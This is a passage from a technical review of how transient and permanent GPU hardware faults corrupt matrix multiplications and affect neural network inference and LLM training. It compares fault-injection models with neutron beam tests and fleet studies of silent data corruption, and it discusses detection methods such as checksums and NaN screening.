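| Location of the fault | Wrong elements in $C$ |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic lane, during one multiply-add | One |
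| One value of $A$ in shared memory | Up to 16 in one row |
| One value of $B$ in shared memory | Up to 16 in one column |
| One value of $A$ in the cache that all SMs share | Up to 1,024 in one row |
| A cache line with 32 neighbouring values of $B$ | Up to 32 whole columns |
| Instruction buffer, while one warp uses it | A 2 × 16 rectangle |
| Circuits that assign or synchronize a block | A 16 × 16 tile |

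The numbers are upper limits because an input of zero can mask an error, and some blocks may read a value before the fault changes it.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues sort GEMM errors into four shapes: a single element, a line along a row or column, a "square" (at least four elements arranged in a rectangle), and randomly scattered elements. They attribute single and line errors mainly to faults in registers and caches, and they attribute square errors to faults that disturb the scheduling or execution of several threads. They do not trace the scattered errors to a cause, but one plausible source is a fault that sends correct results to wrong addresses.

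Hari, Rech and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, measured how often one fault affects a whole warp. They placed an NVIDIA K40 GPU in a neutron beam while it repeated one type of instruction, and recorded the registers whenever the final sum was wrong. ECC protected the registers and caches, so the errors came mostly from unprotected logic and buffers. For fused multiply-add, the basic operation of GEMM, the published ratios are consistent with eight events that corrupted one or two threads and three that corrupted every thread in a warp. Floating-point and integer additions had no warp-wide events.

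Three of the eleven events were warp-wide, and Hari and colleagues conclude that modelling errors in one or two threads is enough to reasonably estimate silent data corruption in programs dominated by arithmetic. But those three events produced at least 96 wrong values, while the other eight produced nine.

The bit patterns also differed from the single-flip model. None of the eight smaller multiply-add events was a single flip; three changed two bits and five changed at least three. With so few events, single flips could still make up as much as 30% of such errors. In integer addition, by contrast, about seven of nine events were single flips.

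### Faults in control and arithmetic circuits

Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management and Control*, studied stuck bits in the circuits that direct the lanes. They simulated about 50,000 stuck-at faults in the logic gates of an open-source GPU model, sorted the effects into 13 error types, and reproduced those effects in software on a real GPU. The 15 test programs included two neural networks, LeNet and the object detector YOLOv3.

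Six of the 13 error types affect every thread in a warp. The outcome depended strongly on which circuit was faulty. Fetch unit faults caused crashes in more than 90% of cases, usually through an illegal memory access. Decoder faults caused crashes in about 70% of cases and silent corruption in about 20%. Warp scheduler faults mostly caused silent corruption.

Scheduler faults often go unnoticed because they can change which threads run without creating an illegal instruction. For example, if thread 0 receives thread 8's identifier, both threads calculate output 8 and no thread calculates output 0. The program finishes normally, and the memory reserved for output 0 keeps its old contents. Of the injected errors that wrongly enabled or disabled individual threads, 61% ended in silent corruption.

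These control circuits are small, but every instruction uses them. In the programs that Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues profiled, only 10% to 40% of instructions used the floating-point unit. The researchers argue that this constant use makes the control circuits likely to age faster. Manufacturers also can't easily protect these circuits with ECC.

Stuck bits in the arithmetic units have a different effect. In *A Multi-level Approach to Evaluate the Impact of GPU Permanent Faults*, Rodriguez Condia, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2022) simulated them using the inputs that LeNet sends to each unit. Of the faults that reached the output of a floating-point instruction, 2.0% to 15.5% changed LeNet's classification, depending on the instruction. Fused multiply-add was the most vulnerable. Faults in the integer units crashed the program in 82% to 97.5% of cases, because the GPU uses integer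 arithmetic to calculate thread identifiers and memory addresses. Extra errors in GPU logic could therefore turn some silent failures into crashes, as extra flips did in the ordinary programs that Sangchoolie and colleagues tested.

### Two GPUs in a neutron beam

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested complete networks in a neutron beam on two NVIDIA GPUs, the K40 and the later V100. The beam was about eight orders of magnitude more intense than natural neutron radiation at sea level, and the tests corresponded to more than 380,000 years of normal operation. Errors occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, so when several output elements were wrong, a single particle was almost always the cause.

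The K40 ran two object detectors, YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN, and the image classifier ResNet. The V100 ran YOLOv3 in 16-bit (FP16) and 32-bit (FP32) floating point. The researchers could narrow the beam enough to miss the K40's main memory, so they tested that GPU with ECC on and off. The V100's memory sits too close to the processor for the beam to miss it, so they kept its ECC on.

They also ran GEMM alone on both GPUs. In most cases, more than one output element was wrong. With ECC on, squares made up a larger share of the silent errors, because ECC corrects many of the memory faults that cause single and line errors but can't correct faults in schedulers or arithmetic units.

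The V100 can also run GEMM on tensor cores, circuits that multiply 4 × 4 matrices in one instruction. Compared with ordinary GPU instructions, tensor cores produced a higher proportion of single-element errors. They lowered the silent error rate for FP16 but raised it by about 20% for FP32, which the hardware must first convert to FP16. Crashes became more common in both formats.

### Error correction and the share of critical errors

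In these tests, a changed detection also counted as a critical error, and all other silent errors counted as tolerable. In YOLOv1, critical errors made up 8% of silent errors with ECC off and 61% with ECC on. In Faster R-CNN, the share rose from 5% to 25% with ECC on. On the V100, where ECC was always on, the share for YOLOv3 was 21% in FP16 and 27% in FP32.

These percentages are shares of the silent errors that remained, so they can rise even if the number of critical errors stays the same. Suppose a network has 100 silent errors in a year, eight of them critical, and ECC removes 80 of the tolerable ones. The critical share rises from 8% to 40%, although the network still has eight critical errors a year.

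The absolute effect of ECC in the beam tests is harder to determine. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues write that the silent error rate was 21% lower with ECC on than with ECC off for YOLOv1, and 13.6% lower for Faster R-CNN. Given the share of silent errors that were critical in each case, this would mean that ECC multiplied the rate of critical errors by six in YOLOv1 and by four in Faster R-CNN, which correcting bits in memory should not do. The percentages may instead be the error rate that remained with ECC on, as a share of the rate with ECC off. The table shows the number of critical errors under each reading, for every 100 silent errors with ECC off.

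| Network | ECC off | ECC on, if the total fell by the stated percentage | ECC on, if the total fell to the stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 8 | 48 | 13 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5 | 22 | 3 |

The right-hand column is more plausible because it fits the paper's conclusion that ECC greatly reduces tolerable errors but not critical ones, and it is closer to the roughly tenfold reduction the researchers give for GEMM. But they also write that ECC is less effective for neural networks than for other programs, which fits the literal wording better. Either way, the 61% figure is not evidence that ECC made YOLOv1 less safe.

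Crashes were more common than silent errors in every configuration. ECC increased the crash rate by up to 30% because it stops the program when it detects a double-bit error that might otherwise go unnoticed.

### Reproducing the beam errors in software

A beam test gives realistic errors but can't show where each one began. To look for the source of the critical errors, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues modified NVBitFI, a tool that changes register values while a program runs on a real GPU. They injected more than 35,000 faults using four models:

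- a single bit flip in the result of one instruction
- a random value in place of that result
- random values in place of the results in all 32 threads of a warp
- zeros in place of the results in all 32 threads of a warp

In GEMM, a single bit flip always produced one wrong element. The warp-wide fault models produced square patterns of wrong elements in 99% of FP16 errors and 95% of FP32 errors when GEMM ran without tensor cores. Single flips therefore could not reproduce the most common error shapes in the beam experiments.

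The table shows the share of YOLOv3's silent errors that were critical. The values for single flips and the mix are calculated from ratios in the paper.

| Source of the errors | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit flip | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| One random value | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Random values across a warp | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| Mix of all four models | 24.2% | 27.1% |
| Neutron beam, ECC on | 21% | 27% |

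The share of errors that were critical was 3.53 times as high with a mix of fault models as with single bit flips in FP16, and 8.66 times as high in FP32. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues conclude that simulating only single bit flips can seriously underestimate how critical GPU errors are, and that a mix of fault models closely matches the results of beam experiments.

The factor of 8.66 is very uncertain. The researchers injected 2,000 single flips into the FP32 network, and 2.9% of them, or about 58, caused a silent error. Only 3.1% of those errors, or about two, were critical. With so few critical errors, the true factor could be as low as two or higher than 50. The FP16 factor is less uncertain, at roughly two to seven, because it is based on about 13 critical errors.

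Both factors also compare shares, so they don't account for how often an injected fault caused any silent error. In FP32, 25.7% of injections from the mix caused one, almost nine times the rate for single flips. Per injected fault, the mix was therefore nearly 80 times as likely as a single flip to change a detection. The corresponding factor in FP16 is about 10, and neither figure is a failure rate per hour.

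In FP32, replacing a single bit flip with one random value raised the critical share by 36 percentage points, and extending the random values to all 32 threads of a warp added only 11 more. A single flip hits the top exponent bit once in 32 trials, but a random 32-bit pattern encodes an invalid value or a number above 1,000 in magnitude almost half the time. Much of the apparent effect of structure in FP32 therefore comes from assuming that a faulty circuit returns completely random values. In FP16, the two steps had about equal effects, at 20 and 19 points.

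### How well the mix matches the beam

The researchers chose the frames for their injections from those that had already produced critical errors in the beam. This saved time, but these frames may be unusually prone to errors. In *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026) tested two vision transformers in a neutron beam and in software, using images on which the network was very confident and others on which its top two classes were almost tied. The rate of critical errors varied up to tenfold between sets of images.

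Choosing fragile frames would raise the critical share in the injection tests but not in the beam tests, so part of the match between the mix and the beam results could be a coincidence. This affects the comparison between the mix and single flips less, because both used the same frames.

The match also depends on the mix of fault models. The study injected each of its four models equally often, regardless of how often the hardware produces such faults. Two of the models are warp-wide, so half the injections were too. Hari and colleagues found that warp-wide events made up about a quarter of the wrong results from fused multiply-add. Their sample was small and came from a K40, so it can't be used to set the weights for a V100, but it doesn't support equal weights either.

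Even with equal numbers of injections, the critical share depends on how the fault models' results are averaged. In FP32, single flips and zeros rarely caused silent errors, so about 93% of the mix's silent errors must have come from the two random-value models, which had critical shares of 39% and 50%. Pooling all the silent errors would give a critical share of at least 36%, compared with 27% in the beam. The reported 27.1% appears to be a simple average of the four models' shares, which gives the milder models much more influence than pooling does.

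These problems make the agreement between the mix and the beam weak evidence for those four models in those proportions. The single-flip model still fits poorly. Its shares of 3.1% and 6.9% are far below the beam's 27% and 21%, even though the injections used frames that were known to fail.

Simple fault injections can still be useful for estimating the total rate of silent errors, even when they misjudge how many of those errors change a network's decision. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* compares injection-based predictions with beam tests equivalent to more than 13 million years of natural exposure. Most of the predictions for silent errors were within a factor of five of the measured rates.

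New studies still commonly use bit flips. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected them into the instructions of six small language models on an A100 GPU. Most experiments used one flip per run, and the others used up to eight. They chose each flip's instruction, register and bit independently, so eight flips would usually corrupt unrelated calculations, unlike a scheduler fault that corrupts 32 neighbouring threads.

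Extra random flips mainly add more chances of failure. In an emulated FP32 tensor core, Ahmadilivani and colleagues found that one flip changed the output in 5.3% of trials and six flips did so in 22.8%. If each of the six flips had an independent 5.3% chance of changing the output, the rate would be 28%. Random flips did not reinforce one another in this test, so adding more of them does not replace modelling a shared fault.

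### Six hundred million wrong values

Beam tests cover transient faults. The most detailed evidence on permanent faults comes from *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They simulated stuck-at faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU design of the kind used for machine learning, reduced to two streaming multiprocessors (SMs). They ran 63 small test programs covering addition, multiplication, fused multiply-add and general matrix multiplication (GEMM) in several number formats. The simulations took more than three million simulator hours.

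About 25,000 combinations of fault and program ended in silent corruption, and another 28,000 ended in a detected error or a hang. The silent cases contained roughly 600 million wrong values, an average of 24,000 each.

| Type of wrong value | Share of all wrong values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Other valid number | 48.31% |
| Infinity | 0.62% |
| NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation) | 0.39% |

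Zeros were common partly because the test programs' output memory contained zeros at the start. If a control fault stops a warp from writing its results, those zeros remain. A real network often reuses memory from earlier calculations, so the same fault would still lose the results but could leave old numbers in their place.

The amount of output a fault corrupted depended on which circuit was faulty. Faults in control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of one SM's output. Faults in the arithmetic units and tensor cores usually corrupted much less, but these units occupy most of the chip's area and so contain more possible faults. In a GPU model with two SMs, losing one SM's entire output corrupts half the result. On a GPU with 100 SMs that share the work evenly, the same fault would corrupt about 1%.

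Counting wrong values gives much more weight to faults that corrupt many values. Suppose 99 arithmetic faults each change ten values to wrong nonzero numbers, and one control fault replaces 10,000 values with zeros. Zeros then make up 91% of the wrong values, even though only one of the 100 faults produced them. The 50.68% figure is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen wrong value is zero, which could be very different from the probability that a randomly chosen fault produces zeros.

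The wrong values also followed regular patterns in memory. Tung and colleagues grouped addresses by their position within sets of 32, the number of threads in a warp. Faults in the tensor cores produced errors every 16 positions, faults in the floating-point arithmetic units produced them every 4, and faults in caches and control logic produced them at other intervals. These patterns arise because threads share hardware. For example, if 16 lanes serve a warp of 32 threads, threads 5 and 21 use the same lane, so a defect in that lane causes an error every 16 positions.

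An injector that scatters errors at random would miss these patterns, and Tung and colleagues use their statistics to propose a template for more realistic software injection. But their results describe permanent faults. A stuck gate can disrupt every warp that uses it, whereas a neutron may disrupt one warp once, so the average of 24,000 wrong values per case would be a poor estimate of the effect of a particle strike.

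The test programs were also much simpler than a neural network, with no later layers to mask or amplify an error and no predicted class to change. The results describe errors in the output of a kernel, a single program running on the GPU, but can't show how many would be critical.

### Why the bit counts disagree

Excluding zeros, infinities and NaNs, less than 40% of the wrong values differed from the correct value in only one bit, whichever circuit contained the fault. Tung and colleagues contrast this with reports from data-centre CPUs, where 72% to 98% of bit-flip errors involved one bit.

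Hardware differences may explain part of the gap, but the two kinds of study also cover different faults. The CPU errors came from machines in service, whose defects had escaped earlier tests. Tung and colleagues sampled stuck-at faults from across the SM's logic and kept those that the test programs could activate. They also counted every wrong value, so one fault that repeatedly changes several bits can dominate the total.

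GPU studies conflict in a similar way. In the simulations by Rodriguez Condia and colleagues, about 90% of the errors in floating-point results were single-bit. They compared the output of one instruction with its correct value, while Tung and colleagues compared the final contents of memory. Later arithmetic can turn a one-bit error into a multi-bit error. For example, if a fault changes the lowest bit of an instruction's result, making it 1 instead of 0, and the program then adds 7, the result is 8 (1000 in binary) instead of 7 (0111), so all four bits are wrong.

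Both descriptions can therefore be correct, each at a different point in the same calculation. A fault injector that changes instruction results needs the bit patterns found in those results, while one that changes a layer's finished output needs the patterns found in memory.

Findings about which bits are wrong are harder to reconcile. Rodriguez Condia and colleagues found that errors reached the exponent more often than the mantissa, but Tung and colleagues found that exponent bits flipped least. The first study used an older, simpler GPU design with real inputs from LeNet, while the second used a modern design with artificial test patterns. The disagreement matters because exponent errors cause most of the damage in floating-point networks. If Tung and colleagues are right about modern GPUs, injecting uniformly random values would overstate the size of a typical error.

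### What screening for NaN can catch

Many systems check for silent corruption by looking for NaN and infinity, since both are easy to detect and rare in a healthy network. Only 1.01% of the wrong values in the gate-level study would trigger such a check. Tung and colleagues conclude that this screening may catch only a small subset of silent corruptions.

Screening for special values could catch more or less than 1% of faults. If special values were spread evenly over all the errors, a fault that corrupted 300 values would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. If they came from a few faults that each turned thousands of results into NaN, screening would miss nearly all the other faults. The actual fraction is probably between these extremes, because special values were more common with tensor-core faults than with control faults. To settle this, researchers would need to report the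 share of faults that produce at least one special value.

The rate of NaN and infinity also depends on the numbers in the calculation. Tung and colleagues say these values are rare because every exponent bit must be 1, which usually requires several flips. But a number from 1 up to 2 already has every exponent bit except the top one set to 1, so flipping that bit turns it into infinity or NaN. Numbers from 0.25 up to 1 need only two flips. Activations in a neural network often fall in these ranges, so the rate could differ between a real network and artificial inputs.

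A check placed later in the network may catch more errors. If one element of $A$ is NaN, every sum that includes it is also NaN, so the next GEMM can fill a whole row of its output with NaN. Very large finite values can also overflow to infinity in later layers, especially in FP16.

Checking for unusually large values is a natural addition. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* describes a method tuned to the maximum corrupted values found in experiments. In tests of 12 vision transformers on two GPU architectures, the method could correct 90.7% of critical failures caused by transient faults and increased execution time by as little as 5.61%.

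Neither kind of check would detect a block of zeros or old results, since those are ordinary numbers of normal size. In the YOLOv3 experiments, zeroing one warp's results caused a silent error in only 4.0% of FP32 injections, but a permanent control fault can remove thousands of results. Row and column checksums, which the *Strix* design uses for systolic arrays, could detect many of these losses because the missing values would change the totals.

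## Persistent hardware defects in training and running language models

A defective GPU can use the same faulty circuit millions of times during one training run, and each update can store part of the resulting error in the model's weights. Recurring errors can therefore do harm that a single bit flip can't, even if each one is small.

### How an error reaches the weights

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The model makes predictions for a batch of text, and the software calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. A backward pass then calculates the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Finally, an algorithm called the optimizer moves every weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss.

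For a layer with inputs $X$ and weights $W$, each step needs three matrix multiplications:

$$Y=XW,\qquad G_X=G_YW^{\mathsf T},\qquad G_W=X^{\mathsf T}G_Y .$$

$Y$ is the layer's forward output, and $G_Y$ is the gradient from the next layer. The input gradient $G_X$ goes to the previous layer, and the weight gradient $G_W$ goes to the optimizer. The table shows how far an error in each product can spread within one step.

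| Wrong result | Loss in that step | Weight gradients affected |
|---|---|---|
| Forward output | Can be wrong | Potentially those of every layer |
| Input gradient | Correct | Those of all earlier layers |
| Weight gradient | Correct | Only that layer's |

Large training runs usually use data parallelism. Each of $N$ GPUs, or groups of GPUs, holds a copy of the model and processes different text, and the copies average their weight gradients before each update. Averaging divides a finite error from one copy by $N$ but spreads it to every copy. The copies stay identical, so comparing their weights doesn't reveal the fault. Averaging doesn't reduce a NaN, which also spreads to every copy.

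The optimizer also limits some errors. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. To update the weight, it divides the first average by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. With common settings, a new gradient contributes 10% to the first average and 0.1% to the second. A single enormous gradient of size $E$ therefore moves the weight by about $0.1E/\sqrt{0.001E^2}$, or 3.2, times the learning rate at first. Later steps bring the total to about 32 times the learning rate as the first average fades, however large $E$ is, provided its square doesn't overflow.

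The second average fades much more slowly. If $E$ is 1,000 times the normal gradient, later updates to that weight start about 30 times too small and take roughly 7,000 steps to recover. A defect that repeats the error every few hundred steps would keep the weight almost frozen.

### One error compared with a recurring error

A model with a single weight shows why recurrence matters. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12hw^2$, so the best weight is zero, and a simpler optimizer than Adam subtracts the gradient times a learning rate $\eta$. If a fault adds an error $b_t$ to the gradient at step $t$, the update is

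$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,(hw_t+b_t).$$

The table gives the result for $h=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and errors of size 1.

| When the error occurs | Distance from the best weight |
|---|---|
| Once | 0.01 at first, below 0.0001 after 500 steps |
| Every step, with a random sign | About 0.07 |
| Every step, with the same sign | 1 |

Training corrects an isolated error, and random errors partly cancel. With a constant error, training settles at $-b/h$, and a lower learning rate doesn't reduce this displacement. Averaging over 16 GPUs would divide the displacement by 16 in all three cases. Most real defects probably fall between the random and constant cases, because the sign and size of an error depend on the data as well as on the faulty bit.

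### Hardware-derived errors in 7,664 training runs

*LLM-PRISM* tested how errors from simulated circuits affect complete training runs. The researchers injected stuck-at faults into the RTL design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and collected more than 6,000 error signatures. They sampled each type of circuit in proportion to its area and used inputs recorded from real training. One tensor-core fault produced 3 × 3 patches of wrong values with the same bit flipped in each. A stuck output bit in a multiply-add unit left most results correct but caused occasional very large errors. A fault in a cache line corrupted a whole matrix row.

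The researchers then reproduced such errors in Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, using only error signatures that the GPU's error detection had missed. They described each fault with seven parameters.

| Parameter | What it specifies | During one run |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The faulty GPU | Fixed |
| Fault checkpoint | The step at which errors begin | Fixed |
| Error rate | The probability of an error in each eligible step | Fixed |
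| Layer | The part of the model affected | Redrawn |
| Training phase | Forward output, input gradient or weight gradient | Redrawn |
| Fault density | The share of wrong values in the affected tile | Redrawn |
| Bit-flip profile | Which bits flip and how many | Redrawn |

The experiments included 4,681 training runs of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, and 2,983 of GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million. The runs covered FP16, BF16 and the 8-bit floating-point format FP8. Each run used the WikiText dataset and 16 H100 GPUs, of which at most one was faulty.

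Redrawing four of the parameters makes the injected errors less persistent than those of a real stuck bit, which keeps its position and polarity. The injected errors recur on one GPU but probably don't push the weights consistently in one direction. At an error rate of 1.0, the injection also appears to corrupt one layer's result per step, whereas a permanently stuck circuit could corrupt the results of many layers. Both choices may make the estimated damage too low.

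The researchers also gave single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit patterns, although multi-bit errors were more common in the gate-level simulations by Tung and colleagues.

### Four failure modes

When the loss becomes NaN, the software skips that update and halves the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero. The researchers found four patterns of failure:

- **Spike-and-recover:** Occasional NaNs interrupt training, but the loss returns to its normal course.
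- **Spike-and-degrade:** NaNs are so frequent that the optimizer skips many updates, and the loss rises.
- **Silent degradation:** No NaN appears, but wrong updates leave the loss above normal.
- **Gradual drift:** The loss looks normal while the weights move steadily away from those of a fault-free run.

Only spike-and-recover would appear in a test with a single injected error, which explains why such tests tend to find training resilient.

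Depending on the format and model size, 57% to 76% of runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value of 28.54. The table gives the outcomes for GPT-2 Small, with the unchanged share calculated from the other two shares.

| Format | Unchanged | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

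In FP16 at an error rate of 1.0, median perplexity was 28.58, within the normal variation between fault-free runs, but the 95th percentile was 192.4, nearly seven times the baseline. The high-perplexity runs had converged to a poor model without crashing.

Error rates from 0.001 to 0.01 had no detectable effect on perplexity, but degradation began at 0.05. Faults that began earlier did more harm. The researchers attribute this to partly trained models being more sensitive, but a fault that starts earlier also corrupts more training steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

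The phase of training mattered more than whether the NaN check was on. At matched error rates, faults in forward outputs and input gradients caused the most crashes, at rates around 60%, while faults in weight gradients had little effect. *LLM-PRISM* attributes the difference partly to averaging, which divides a weight-gradient error by $N$. But in purely data-parallel training, finite errors in forward outputs and input gradients also reach the other GPUs only through averaged weight gradients. A better explanation is that these errors spread to many weights and have more chances to become NaN, which averaging can't remove.

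GPT-2 Medium models from the spike-and-recover and gradual-drift groups had near-normal perplexity but were less accurate than fault-free models on children's-book passages and pronoun problems.

The study included no matching runs with independent bit flips, which is its largest gap for judging fault models. It therefore shows what recurring, hardware-derived errors can do, but not how much of the damage comes from their structure. It also assumed one defect at a time, and its models were thousands of times smaller than the largest language models.

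### Why the format ranking reverses

*LLM-PRISM* ranks FP8 as the most resilient format, followed by BF16 and FP16, because perplexity varied least among the FP8 runs. However, FP8 runs crashed most often and FP16 runs least often. Crashed runs have no final perplexity, so a format looks more consistent if its damaged runs crash instead of finishing with high perplexity. Developers who can restart from a saved checkpoint might prefer a crash to a poorly trained model, but FP8 still had the smallest share of undamaged runs.

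The researchers attribute the crashes in BF16 and FP8 to these formats' narrower ranges, and the large but finite errors in FP16 to its wider range. But BF16 by definition has a wider range than FP16. FP8 has two common versions, which divide their bits differently between exponent and mantissa and so have different ranges.

| Format | Exponent bits | Largest finite value | Multiplier when the top exponent bit flips from 0 to 1 |
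|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 65,504 | 65,536 |
| BF16 | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8, version E4M3 | 4 | 448 | 256 |
| FP8, version E5M2 | 5 | 57,344 | 65,536 |

This flip changes 0.02 to about 1,300 in FP16 but to 7 × 10³⁶ in BF16. Multiplying two numbers as large as the BF16 error overflows to infinity even in 32-bit arithmetic, and subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN. An error of 1,300 is more likely to stay finite and damage the model without stopping the run. The difference in range can therefore explain why BF16 has a higher crash rate while FP16 suffers silent damage. The narrow-range explanation is also plausible for FP8, where large errors either saturate at the format's limit or become NaN.

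### Training on machines with real defects

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran identical training on both. The software executed every operation in a fixed order, so any difference between the results had to come from the hardware.

They first compared the output of each attention and feed-forward block with the correct values, which they then copied to the faulty machine so that errors couldn't accumulate. The worst machine got 2.9% of the attention outputs wrong, another got fewer than one in ten billion wrong, and three produced no errors in this test. Errors often arrived in bursts separated by long periods of correct output. The injector in *LLM-PRISM* generates errors independently at each step, so it wouldn't reproduce these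 bursts.

Some errors were huge relative to the correct values, but they changed the complete gradient only modestly. When the researchers synchronized the weights only after each step, the erroneous gradient differed from the correct one by at most 5.1% of the correct gradient's size.

Without synchronization, the losses on the two machines remained nearly identical during pretraining, while the weights drifted apart. One machine produced no difference for 450 steps and then diverged quickly. Most machines drifted at similar rates despite very different error frequencies, so Ma and colleagues suggest that an error mainly moves training onto another path. If so, a single flip could start the same drift, and the distance between two sets of weights is weak evidence of accumulated harm. This also applies to the gradual drift in *LLM-PRISM*, although the drop in test accuracy there is separate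 evidence of damage.

In most cases, fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on a faulty machine similarly changed no more of its answers than a different random ordering of the training data did. On some machines, the loss spiked and then recovered. On one, the spike came near the end of training, and the finished model scored zero on the reading test CosmosQA, compared with 90.8% for the model from the healthy machine.

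Each model in these experiments trained entirely on one faulty machine, so there were no healthy copies to dilute the errors. However, the runs were short, and the measurements reduced the number of errors. One machine rarely failed when the researchers compared every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when the researchers synchronized less often. Frequent checking leaves the processor idle more of the time, which may keep a marginal circuit from failing.

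Other studies suggest that the outcome depends on the model and error density. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* also used defective hardware. It reported NaNs in larger models and a strong link between damage and training stability. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that dense injected faults made unprotected training diverge.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, 2026) studies intermittent errors injected into the matrix-multiply instructions of models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Recomputing the latest training step after detecting a harmful update limited the damage. However, a permanently stuck bit could produce the same wrong result again unless the repeated step runs on another GPU.

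### Why alarms miss most defects

*Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023), a dissertation that includes a study with Google engineers, describes more than 2.9 million fault injections into training. Its fault models account for accelerators' reuse of signals, which lets one faulty signal corrupt a whole set of outputs. The experiments covered transient and permanent faults and found four delayed outcomes, including slow and sharp declines in accuracy.

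The study also derived conditions that a fault must meet to cause such outcomes and used them to build a detector. The detector checks whether the optimizer's running averages, or the running variances in some normalization layers, exceed calculated limits. Detection and recovery needed 24 to 32 lines of code and slowed training by at most 0.025%.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, tested this detector at ByteDance. The detector found 50% of defective GPUs and 33% of injected faults, on average 25 steps after the error. Monitoring the loss alone found 16% of injected faults, after an average of 127 steps. The detector may have done worse here than in its original tests because language models usually lack the type of normalization layer that keeps running variances.

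In another test, Zheng and colleagues changed a random 10% of tensor values by 1% or 10%. At first, the loss differed from that of the normal run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. Detecting most GPUs that corrupt results intermittently would therefore require a more direct check than the loss.

Ma and colleagues couldn't make checksums detect errors reliably. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, had more success by calculating checksums from the GPU's 32-bit running sums before the GPU rounded them to BF16. With BF16 checksums, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected as often. They also compared the results of calculations that training already performs twice.

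### How often silent corruption occurs

Published counts of silent corruption measure different things. Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta used 16,384 GPUs, which works out to one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Google's estimate can't be converted to an hourly rate per chip without the number of chips.

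More recently, Lei and colleagues monitored ByteDance's production training for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss, so counts of interrupted jobs, like Meta's, could miss most silent corruption. ByteDance's count is also a minimum, because the monitoring system ran some checks on only a sample of operations and missed another faulty GPU that the researchers found later.

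Each of the 18 incidents recurred on the GPU where it first occurred, at intervals from seconds to days. With so few cases, transient faults could still make up about 15% of incidents, but the evidence clearly favours persistent defects as the main problem in this fleet. Persistent defects can still have unpredictable effects. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run diverged.

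The wrong values also had structure. One GPU's errors appeared at regular intervals along both dimensions of a 768 × 2,048 output, mostly in groups of four neighbouring values. The researchers traced them to the matrix unit in one part of the chip. Another GPU flipped a single bit of a stored 32-bit value without triggering ECC. Simulating independent bit flips would reproduce that error but not its tendency to recur on the same device.

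Zheng and colleagues report 40 defective GPUs in production. Both studies cover ByteDance clusters and may overlap, so their counts shouldn't be added. When the researchers reran the workload that had exposed each defect, the share of attempts that gave a wrong result ranged from one in 100 million to 100%. This range explains why standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices.

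In a closer study of 23 GPUs, only a quarter of the defects appeared during testing before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year. Four of these GPUs had faults in matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in FP16 and BF16 on their tensor cores but failed in other formats. The number format can therefore determine whether a calculation uses the defective circuit. The format comparison in *LLM-PRISM* leaves out this effect.

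*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's machines that about 1,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that silently corrupt data. The rate on individual platforms ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. Among AI accelerators already known to be defective, the median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked training, or one every 45 days.

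As a rough illustration, a cluster of 16,384 chips would contain about 16 such defects. If each defective chip had the median error rate, the cluster would produce a wrong output about every three days. The real error rate could be higher because a few very bad chips can cause most of the errors, or lower because operators remove defective chips as they find them.

### Faults while a model is running

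Inference doesn't change the weights, so a wrong result affects later work only through stored data, such as the text generated so far. A defective GPU can still make similar errors in every response. The instruction-level tests by Chai and colleagues don't cover these repeated errors, because each random flip occurred only once.

With one flip, 21.7% of runs crashed or produced different text, and with eight, 85.6% did. If each of the eight flips had an independent 21.7% chance of causing a problem, the expected rate would be $1-(1-0.217)^8$, or 85.9%. As in the tensor-core tests by Ahmadilivani and colleagues, random flips did not seem to make one another more harmful.

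Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit register silently changed the output in about 24% of runs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, compared with less than 1% for low-order bits. Of 200 silent errors the researchers traced, 89% came from wrong numerical values and 11% from wrong memory addresses. The final output layer was the most vulnerable component, and normalization layers were the least vulnerable.

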